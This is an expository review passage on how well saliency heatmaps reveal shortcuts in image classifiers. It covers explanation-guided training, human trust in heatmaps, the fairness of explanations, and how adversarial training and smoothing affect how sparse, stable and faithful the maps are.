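Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on pictures in which they had planted shortcuts. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised ten dog breeds. For one class in each task, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to pictures of other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85 percent of the time. For the comparison networks, the figure was below 10 percent.

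They then measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one with all its heat on the shortcut, using the structural similarity index. These are the results for bone age:

| Picture and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
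| Blur, network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The team reads scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also to a fair degree when the network did not. Guided Backprop scored highest in both cases, as expected, because it traces edges and printed letters have many of them. Feature leakage may also contribute to the false alarms, because these were standard networks. None of the methods showed the blur clearly.

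An engineer who doesn't suspect that the network relies on a tag may inspect only pictures without one, where the heatmap has no tag to highlight. On such pictures, gradient maps from networks with and without the shortcut differed, with a similarity of only 0.37. But the engineer has no shortcut-free copy of the network to compare against, and wouldn't know which differences were suspicious.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that aren't heatmaps. Influence functions, which list influential training pictures, can reveal the tag if the user chooses a test picture with a tag and notices that the listed pictures have tags too. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies:

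1. Collect pictures that share the concept, such as a hospital tag.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell them from other pictures by the network's internal responses $h$. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the concept.
3. For each picture of the class, compute $\nabla_h S_c \cdot v$, the rate at which the class score rises as the responses move in that direction.
4. Report the share of pictures for which this rate is positive.

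TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the team tested for them. When they tested only the wrist, finger joints and other parts that a radiologist would check, the scores didn't differ significantly between networks with and without a shortcut. An automatic version of the method looks for concepts by cutting pictures into segments, but this step isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the pictures and didn't work for stripes or blur.

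In a final experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw only the predictions gave the shortcut-reliant classifier a median rating of 4. People who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, whether or not the team had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only those who saw TCAV results and were also warned rejected it, with a median of 2. The drop from 4 to 3 suggests explanations made people somewhat more cautious. But people who saw influential training pictures gave the sound classifier a 3 as well, so some of this caution was misplaced.

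In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their trial of the known-shortcut score, a heatmap of pure noise got 0.965, while a perfect one got 1. They proposed replacing the human user with a second classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on pictures of simple shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks, then had to sort the explanations of the other 60 by whether the network relied on the shortcut. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

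| Shortcut | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 80% | 74% |

Even for pictures of the shortcut's class without the noise, the second classifier gave the right answer from heatmaps 86 percent of the time. Explanations can therefore contain traces of a shortcut that people often can't see. However, the second classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect. A hospital with one suspect network has no such collection, and to build one it would already have to know which shortcut to test for. *Mask of Truth* describes a similar limitation in medical imaging, where methods for detecting shortcuts often look for a single bias and rely on prior knowledge of it.

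### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Blur is hard to detect as a shortcut partly because a heatmap scores only locations, and shape, texture, colour and sharpness all occupy the same pixels.

Suppose a region has just two pixels, with values 0.8 and 0.2. One classifier adds them, so it responds to brightness. Another subtracts the second from the first, so it responds to contrast, a very simple kind of texture:

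| | Brightness classifier, $x_1 + x_2$ | Texture classifier, $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Size of the gradient at each pixel | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Score after blacking out the region | 0 | 0 |
| Score after brightening both pixels by 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Score after blurring both pixels to their average | 1.0 | 0 |

A gradient map that ignores signs is identical for the two classifiers, and blacking out the region removes the whole score for both. Only an edit that changes one property and preserves the other can tell them apart. A heatmap concentrated entirely on the object may therefore look reassuring even when the classifier uses only the object's tint.

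Even if the shortcut has an obvious location, the number of heatmaps that highlight it can be a poor measure of the bias. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five versions of AlexNet, an early deep network, to tell doctors from nurses, changing the mix of men and women in the training pictures. For each version, they inspected 200 Grad-CAM maps and counted those that highlighted the face, hair or head. When every doctor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, the network recognised 81 percent of male doctors but only 63 percent of female doctors, and 38 maps highlighted those areas. With equal numbers of men and women, it recognised 79 percent of male doctors and 82 percent of female doctors, and 32 maps still did so. An auditor with only the balanced network would have found 32 suspicious maps without knowing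 that this many appear even when the training data is balanced.

Explanations that name a concept can suggest a more specific test. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), the explanations suggested that blue or purple skin markings affected how a model that takes both pictures and text judged skin lesions. To check this, the researchers drew coloured dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin. The dots affected the model's judgements for both lighter and darker skin when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only for darker skin when it contained some, as the explanations had predicted. As with the horse tags, the edited pictures are firmer evidence than the explanations, but the researchers used the explanations to decide what to edit.

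### Training the heatmap to look right

If a heatmap that highlights the wrong region can reveal a shortcut, one possible remedy is to train the network until its heatmaps highlight the relevant region. This is one form of explanation-guided learning, which uses human markings of the relevant evidence during training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tested whether such training changes what a network relies on or only what its heatmaps look like.

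David Dembinsky and colleagues pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs, so they knew the exact outline of each garment. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the garment, or a tint over the whole picture. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the label in 95 percent of the training pictures. The networks then minimised

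$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{guide}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. The team compared four kinds of guidance:

| Guidance | What it penalises during training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | errors in labelling the garment alone on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | confidence in any label when the garment is covered |
| Invariance | heat outside the garment in the gradient map |
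| Alignment | a poor match between the gradient map and the garment's outline |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the network's training pictures, while Invariance and Alignment act only through the heatmap. To measure reliance, the team subtracted a network's accuracy on pictures of the shortcut alone from its accuracy on pictures of the garment alone. For example, a network that correctly labels 60 percent of the garments and 90 percent of the shortcuts scores −30 points.

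Sufficiency worked best at changing the networks. When the shortcut no longer matched the label, it raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for the heatmap penalties. It also gave the most consistent shift from shortcut to garment for the coloured square and for backgrounds that nearly always matched the label. It was less effective against the tint, because a garment cut out of a tinted picture is still tinted.

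The heatmap penalties were better at making maps look right. On average, Invariance and Alignment moved up to 14 percentage points more of the heat onto the garment. The improvement was clearer in gradient-based maps, the kind used in training, than in maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP. If the networks had switched to relying on the garment, occlusion should show it too, so part of the improvement probably came from training the gradients alone.

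Faithfulness, measured by removing pixels, followed neither pattern. The clearest case was a ResNet18 trained with all four kinds of guidance on pictures where the square nearly always matched the label. It became more accurate without the shortcut, relied more on the garment and had more heat on the garment, yet its maps scored as less faithful than before on the removal test. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heat shifted to the garment more than the network's reliance did, so the new maps understated how much the network still used the square. The old maps, which highlighted the square, looked worse but showed more accurately what the network relied on.

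The pictures were artificial. The team also chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the same shortcut-free test that they report, so the accuracy gains may be slightly overstated. This doesn't weaken the main finding, because the measures disagreed even for networks selected to do well on that test. The result also supports the doubt about Debiased-CAM, whose maps of blurred photographs may have improved more than the network's use of the object.

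### What people conclude from a heatmap

Hospital staff who review a chest X-ray classifier may assume that its diagnosis is right if the heatmap highlights an abnormality. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, with three networks and 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps. Radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of finding. Even when the networks were right, at most about 15 percent of the heat lay inside the boxes. When the networks named the wrong finding, the maps still tended to highlight real abnormalities, with 9.8 percent more heat on them than expected by chance.

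For one of the networks, a transformer called Swin-B, just over half of the missed findings were "attentive" misses, in which the map highlighted the finding but the network didn't report it. Every enlarged heart it missed was an attentive miss. These maps may be faithful, since a network can use the right region and still reach the wrong conclusion. But a reviewer who approved every prediction whose map highlighted an abnormality would approve many mistakes.

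The study used one image collection and rather coarse bounding boxes, and its selection rule excluded three important findings, including collapsed lungs. One network, DenseNet-121, narrowly failed the weight-randomisation test, so its maps need extra caution.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether 166 graduates in information and communication technology could tell from heatmaps how good a classifier is. Each person saw Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME maps for 12 classes of ImageNet photographs, with three maps per class. They estimated how often ResNet-50 labelled the class correctly, then predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly.

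| Maps shown | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided Backprop | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, but the differences were small. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

More worryingly, people trusted the three kinds of map about equally, although Guided Backprop draws almost the same map for every class. Guided Backprop also scored best on four of the study's seven mathematical measures, including the deletion test. In two of the three groups, people tended to estimate accuracy less well when the maps changed less in response to slight changes in the picture. So a developer who chose a method by its scores, or by how much users liked it, could easily miss the method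 that helped users most.

Professionals can also be misled by a biased classifier. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues gave case descriptions to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Without AI, their diagnoses were about 73 percent accurate. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Models trained to be biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps didn't make up the loss. One of these models tended to predict pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. To recognise the shortcut, a clinician would have had to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age.

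A more recent experiment found clinicians harder to mislead. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin images, giving them heatmaps, similar images, written explanations from a language model or no explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people became more accurate, but mainly because they deferred to a good model. When the model was wrong, they tended to follow it. Physicians usually caught its mistakes and did best with the prediction alone. Deference was strongest with the written explanations, so the experiment is weaker evidence about heatmaps. The physicians may also have had an easier job than Jabbour's clinicians, because pneumonia would have been a believable diagnosis in an 80-year-old with breathing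 trouble.

### Do explanations work equally well for everyone?

An explanation method could be reliable on average and still fail more often for one group of people. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey research on this problem and cite evidence that explanations are systematically lower in quality for minorities. That evidence comes from tables of personal data, like those used for loan decisions, rather than from images. They also warn that developers can build a model that makes unfair decisions but produces explanations that look fair.

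Their proposed standard is that people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group:

$$P(E \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b)$$

Here $E$ is the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant information and $A$ the person's group. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get the loan, but the explanation shows debt counting more heavily against one of them. The standard alone can't distinguish a faithful explanation, which correctly reveals unequal treatment, from an unfaithful one, where the model may be treating the applicants alike.

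It is also hard to apply to photographs, because skin tone changes the pixels. *TrustSkin* (2025) compared a facial emotion classifier's Grad-CAM maps for light, medium and dark skin. The comparison relied on visual judgement of selected examples, so it can't show whether the maps are less faithful for one group. The coloured-dot experiment is more rigorous, but it shows that a model's reliance on a shortcut can differ with skin tone, which is a fault in the model, not the explanation.

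Some explanation methods could plausibly treat skin tones differently even if the classifier doesn't. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 1 both to a pixel in a skin lesion and to a pixel of white bedsheet with the value 0.9. If the lesion pixel has the value 0.6 on light skin and 0.2 on dark skin, its score is two thirds of the bedsheet's on light skin and less than a quarter on dark skin. The classifier is equally sensitive to the lesion in both pictures, but a doctor would be more likely to overlook it in the heatmap for the darker skin. To find out how often this happens, researchers could edit the same lesion onto different skin tones and compare its rank in the heatmap with the effect of removing it on the classifier's output.

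## Does making the classifier or the explanation more robust make it more faithful?

An engineer who wants steadier heatmaps can retrain the classifier or smooth the explanation. Retraining changes the network, so a better heatmap afterwards may accurately describe a different network from the original. Smoothing changes only the heatmap, which may then no longer match the network.

### Why adversarial training produces sparse heatmaps

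Adversarial training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $y$ the correct label. For each training picture, the inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without moving any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. In practice, the search takes a few dozen small steps or fewer. Each step moves every pixel value up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and then pulls back any value that has gone too far. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

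Nothing in this formula mentions heatmaps. Its effect on the gradient is easiest to see for a linear score $w \cdot x$. The worst change moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|) = \epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Training against this change therefore acts like a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Such a penalty favours a few large values over many moderate ones. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5. An attack limited by the Euclidean length of the change would instead lower both scores by $5\epsilon$, so training against it would not favour the sparse gradient.

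The same arithmetic applies to the ten-number example, where both classifiers give the picture a score of 2. Lowering every number by a tiny $\epsilon$ reduces the sum classifier's score by $10\epsilon$ and the threshold classifier's by only $3\epsilon$. This fits, but doesn't prove, Shah and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial training leads to the threshold classifier.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their training objective adds two terms to the average loss: $\epsilon$ times a measure of how far a worst-case change can move the score, and $\lambda$ times the size of the weights. They let the numbers of training pictures and hidden units grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink at matching rates. The best networks then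 approach (at least along a subsequence) a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of pictures, $[f]$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$. So when several classifiers fit the data equally well, training selects one that balances small gradients against small weights. One schedule that meets the conditions uses $n$ hidden units for $n$ training pictures and sets both $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ to $n^{-1/3}$. For a million pictures, $\epsilon$ would be 0.01.

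The theorem covers two-class networks with a single hidden layer, in the limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, whereas real classifiers are deep and use a fixed $\epsilon$ in training. It also assumes that training finds the best weights, or nearly the best. Its objective is a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for certain losses.

Lunk and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 with ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradients and raised the share of gradient values close to zero. That share would also rise if the whole gradient shrank, but a sparsity measure that ignores overall size rose too. Training against changes limited by their Euclidean length did not raise the sparsity measure, as the comparison of (3, 4) with (5, 0), which have equal length, would suggest.

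These sparse maps are accurate, because the retrained network is sensitive to fewer pixels. But the penalty also favors gradients that are zero everywhere. Lunk and colleagues interpret their result to mean that the gradient should vanish on many pictures and be sparse on the rest, which lie near the boundary between the classes. As with the capped sum, a vanished gradient would not show a reader which pixels the label depends on.

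### Heatmaps that resemble the picture

People often describe the maps of robust classifiers as clearer, because outlines from the photograph reappear in them. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this resemblance with a quantity they called alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S(x)|}{\lVert\nabla S(x)\rVert}$$

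For a linear classifier that picks one of two labels by the sign of its score, alignment equals robustness, which is the length of the smallest change to the picture that flips the label. With weights (2, −1, 0) and the picture (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), both equal $0.8/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.36. For a picture vector of a given length, the classifier can become more robust only if its weights point closer to the picture's direction or its opposite.

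The equality no longer holds once the classifier adds a constant to its score. Suppose we shift every pixel value by −1 and adjust the constant to compensate, as Kindermans and colleagues did. The classifier behaves as before and its robustness stays at 0.36, but its alignment drops to 0.09. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on how the pixel values are represented.

They then trained 16 networks on MNIST and several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with a different penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Such a penalty makes networks more robust. Median alignment rose with median robustness, although it levelled off on MNIST. Within a single ImageNet network, however, they saw no correlation between a picture's robustness and its alignment. The average trend therefore doesn't help a user decide which individual heatmaps to trust.

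Their explanation is that ImageNet networks are far from linear and that the penalty makes them closer to linear. They also derived a bound on robustness, in which the share due to alignment grew from less than 55 percent to almost 85 percent as the ImageNet networks became more robust.

Alignment is also closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a map that copied the picture would have the highest possible alignment whatever the network relied on.

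Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained standard and robust versions of ResNet-18 to tell apart three types of skin lesion. The robust network's maps were sharper and lay mostly on the lesion, though the team compared them only by eye. Some of the maps highlighted hairs or dark regions instead, and the team listed these as failures. But if the network did use the hairs, those maps were the most useful in the study. The team also found that the size of the changes used in training greatly influenced the maps, so a doctor could get several different heatmaps of one lesion, each explaining a different network.

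### Sparser, but how much more faithful?

Bhusal and colleagues measured the sparsity, stability and faithfulness of heatmaps on the same networks. They trained three versions of each network: one normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra smoothing step inside the network. The pictures came from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each dataset, they averaged the scores over 1,000 test pictures that all three versions labelled correctly.

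The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if every pixel has the same score and close to 1 if a single pixel has all of it. The ROAD score here is the average drop in the network's output as the test removes the top-ranked pixels, so higher is better. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
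| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output-side instability, gradient (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ROAD, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the maps much sparser and somewhat more faithful by the ROAD test. Sparsity and faithfulness didn't increase together on the other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the sparsity of the gradient maps rose from 0.54 to 0.74, while ROAD fell from 0.22 to 0.21 for gradients and from 0.32 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients. On ImageNette, ROAD for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.33 to 0.40, the same gain as on CIFAR-10, although sparsity rose only from 0.63 to 0.66.

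Even the gains on CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret, because the test compares different networks. A larger drop can mean that the map found the important pixels, or that the network is more sensitive to losing any pixels. Scoring each network with pixels removed in random order would help to separate these two possibilities, but Bhusal and colleagues don't report such a score.

Output-side instability compares the change in the map $\phi$ with the change in the logits $z$, over nearby pictures $x'$ that get the same label:

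$$\max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert\,(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\big\rVert}{\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert}$$

Adversarial training made the maps less stable relative to the logits on all three datasets, so the maps can change even when the logits hardly do. Bhusal and colleagues call this a trade-off because the maps also become sparser. But when they added random noise to the pictures, the adversarially trained networks' maps changed less than the standard networks' did.

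The formula may account for part of this contradiction. Adversarial training keeps the logits steady, which shrinks the denominator. If the map changes half as much as before and the logits a quarter as much, the ratio doubles. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score, so a change from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as 200 percent and a change from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as 20 percent. Sparse maps have many tiny scores, so their ratio can be high even if their bright regions stay in place.

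The extra smoothing step blurs the grids $A$ that come out of an early layer:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$G_\sigma$ blurs each grid over areas of 3 by 3 cells, and $\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}$ mixes the blurred grids using learned weights. Adding the result to the original grids preserves their detail. For gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, this reduced instability from 13.12 to 11.77, compared with 11.03 for the standard network. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. Using a median filter instead of the blur did better for gradients on Fashion-MNIST (10.01) but worse for Integrated Gradients, where instability rose from 9.19 to 11.94.

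The effect on faithfulness was also mixed. Blurring raised the ROAD score for gradients on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19, but lowered the score for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST from 0.31 to 0.28. Accuracy fell most on ImageNette, from 96.3 percent for the standard network to 70.8 percent for the adversarially trained one and 66.6 percent for the smoothed one.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate 60 gradient maps each, without saying which network a map came from. The scale ran from 1 to 5:

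| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient to understand the decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58 percent found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. In their comments, students praised maps that matched the object and complained about noise.

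These ratings measure plausibility, because the students saw a picture and a heatmap but could not check whether the highlighted pixels affected the label. They also put more trust in the adversarially trained networks, which made about twice as many mistakes as the standard ones on the study's two datasets.

### A good heatmap of another network

The standard and robust CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies of 90.9 and 80.5 percent, must give different labels to at least a tenth of the test pictures. Even when they agree on a label, they can reach it for different reasons. A hospital that uses the standard network therefore can't use the robust one to explain its diagnoses. To get the clearer maps, it would have to diagnose with the robust network and accept more wrong diagnoses.

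Making a classifier more robust can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) tested nine explanation methods on 12 ImageNet networks. The standard ResNet-50 labelled 76 percent of pictures correctly, and the robust one 56 percent.

In this comparison, gradient-based maps located the object significantly better on robust networks than on standard ones, but maps from Grad-CAM and from methods that hide parts of the picture did not. If adversarial training had made the networks rely much more on the object, the methods that hide parts of the picture should also have located it better. The training therefore seems mainly to have made the gradient easier to read, and to have changed less which regions the network needs.

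In the removal tests, robust networks did better on deletion and standard networks did better on insertion, for every type of explanation tested. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to the networks' confidence. On images it labelled correctly, the standard ResNet-50 gave its answer an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the robust one. If both probabilities fall in a straight line to zero as pixels are removed, the areas under the deletion curves are 0.45 and 0.28. A lower area is better for deletion, so the robust network appears to have the better map. If both probabilities rise in a straight line from zero as pixels return, the areas are the same, but a higher area is better for insertion, so the standard network appears to have the better map. The two networks could therefore get these different scores even if their explanations were equally faithful.

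Tests with DiffROAR and BlockMNIST give stronger evidence, because the gradients of robust networks marked the informative pixels more reliably than those of standard networks. These results support using a robust network as the classifier from the start if the explanation matters enough, but they don't support using a robust network to explain a different one.

### Smoothing the explanation instead

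Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a fix that keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes explanations from a copy with the same weights, in which softplus replaces ReLU. Their limit on how fast the gradient can change direction is proportional to the sharpness $\beta$ of the softplus, so a low $\beta$ gives steadier explanation maps. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 worked well.

When $\beta$ was lowered on manipulated pictures, the smoothed maps again resembled those of the original pictures for all six explanation methods tested. Someone who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed maps directly, but this was substantially harder than attacking the unsmoothed ones.

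SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took more computation, because it needs a separate calculation for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies, while the softplus network needs only one. The two methods are closely related. For a network with a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the softplus gradient equals the average gradient over noisy copies, if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. A lower $\beta$ corresponds to stronger noise.

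The classifier $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows what smoothing can cost. At (0.9, 0.1) the output is 0.9, and the second pixel plays no part in it. Blacking it out changes nothing, and so does brightening it by anything up to 0.8. The gradient is (1, 0). In the softplus version with $\beta = 1$, the second pixel's share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.9-0.1}} = 0.31$$

so almost a third of the credit goes to a pixel that the classifier isn't using. The next table compares this error with the gain in stability, measured by how much credit moves from one pixel to the other between (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51):

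| Explanation | Credit to the unused pixel at (0.9, 0.1) | Credit that moves between the two similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Mild smoothing removes about 95 percent of the flip and hardly affects the map at (0.9, 0.1). Going from $\beta = 10$ to $\beta = 1$ adds very little stability and causes nearly all of the error. SmoothGrad would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, to blur the explanation as much as $\beta = 1$ does.

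Near the tie, however, at (0.51, 0.50), mild smoothing gives the second pixel almost half the credit, although the output there depends only on the first. Whether that is an error depends on the size of change a reader has in mind, because brightening the second pixel by 0.02 would raise the output.

The figure of 0.31 doesn't carry over to real networks, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the size of the numbers inside the network. Rewriting the classifier's output as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(10(x_1 - x_2))/10$ gives the same result for every picture, but with $\beta = 1$ it cuts the unused pixel's share in the smoothed explanation from 0.31 to 0.0003. The plain gradient is the same for both formulas.

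### Training that protects the top pixels

A user usually looks only at the brightest part of a heatmap, so it may be enough to keep the same pixels at the top. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, trained networks for this purpose. Their method, R2ET, starts from the gap between the gradient scores of a top-ranked pixel $i$ and a lower-ranked pixel $j$:

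$$h(x,i,j) = \phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)$$

The ranking of the two pixels flips when the gap becomes negative. If $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the fastest rates at which the two scores can change near the picture, a change of length $\epsilon$ can reduce the gap by at most $\epsilon(L_i + L_j)$. With a gap of 0.3 and rates of 1 each, no change shorter than 0.15 can flip the ranking. Training can therefore protect the ranking by widening the gaps or by reducing the curvature, and R2ET does both:

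$$L_{\text{label}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\sum_{j > k} h(x,i,j) + \lambda_2 \lVert H(x)\rVert$$

The sums compare each of the top $k$ pixels with each of the others, and $H$ is the Hessian.

On CIFAR-10, an attack on a standard network left 66.5 percent of the top 50 features in place. The best version of R2ET, which compares only the feature pairs closest to swapping ranks, kept 78.0 percent. Penalising curvature alone kept 77.1 percent, and widening only the narrowest gaps kept 77.7 percent, so either measure by itself did almost as well on these images. An adversarial training method designed to protect the ranking kept only 61.6 percent, fewer than the standard network, possibly because it used a fast one-step attack during training.

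The "provable" in the title has limits. Chen and colleagues give a lower bound on the average gap across nearby pictures:

$$h(x,i,j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\lVert H_i(x) - H_j(x)\rVert$$

where $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian for pixel $i$. A positive average doesn't rule out a flip at one particular neighbour. The bound also needs a smooth score. For the max classifier at (0.51, 0.50), the Hessian is zero and the gap is 1, so the formula gives an average gap of 1, yet changing each pixel by 0.01 reverses the ranking.

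Another theorem sets an upper limit on the number of steps an attack can take before it either flips a pair or fails, but doesn't guarantee that the attack will take long. A further theorem limits the probability that a random change disturbs the ranking by more than a given amount. It applies only to random changes that preserve the important features, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

A stable ranking may also hide a change in what the network relies on. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, raise this objection to methods that train a network to give matching Grad-CAM maps for a picture and its mirror image, because the maps can match while the evidence differs. They build the training target from the network's outputs instead:

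1. Divide a picture into regions, and add them one at a time. At each step, choose the region that most helps the visible part to support the label and most weakens the label when removed from the full picture.
2. Stop when the visible regions alone give the label a score of 0.7.
3. Flip the picture, and train the network so that the same search picks the corresponding regions in the same order.

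On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised the stability score of a transformer's explanations from 0.14 to 0.27. It also improved the insertion score by 52.1 percent and the deletion score by 62.2 percent, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. The search chooses regions by showing and removing them, much as the insertion and deletion tests do, so part of this gain may come from training on a task similar to the tests. Accuracy on transformed ImageNet pictures, a more independent measure, rose by only 0.55 and 0.33 points in two other networks.

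### When does stability cost faithfulness?

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model therefore has robust explanations without any extra step. For a model that isn't robust, they propose combining it with a kernel, a function that spreads weight over nearby inputs. This makes the explanation strictly more robust but less faithful.

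SmoothGrad shows where the cost comes from. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred classifier, whose score for each picture is the original classifier's average score over noisy versions of that picture. If the original's gradient hardly changes within the range of the noise, the two classifiers have nearly the same map, and the extra stability doesn't make it less faithful. If the gradient changes a lot, the map is faithful to the blurred classifier but not to the one in use.

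A gradient map can change even when the classifier's output stays steady, as the flip in the max classifier's gradient shows. A stable map also requires a robust gradient, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't directly require.

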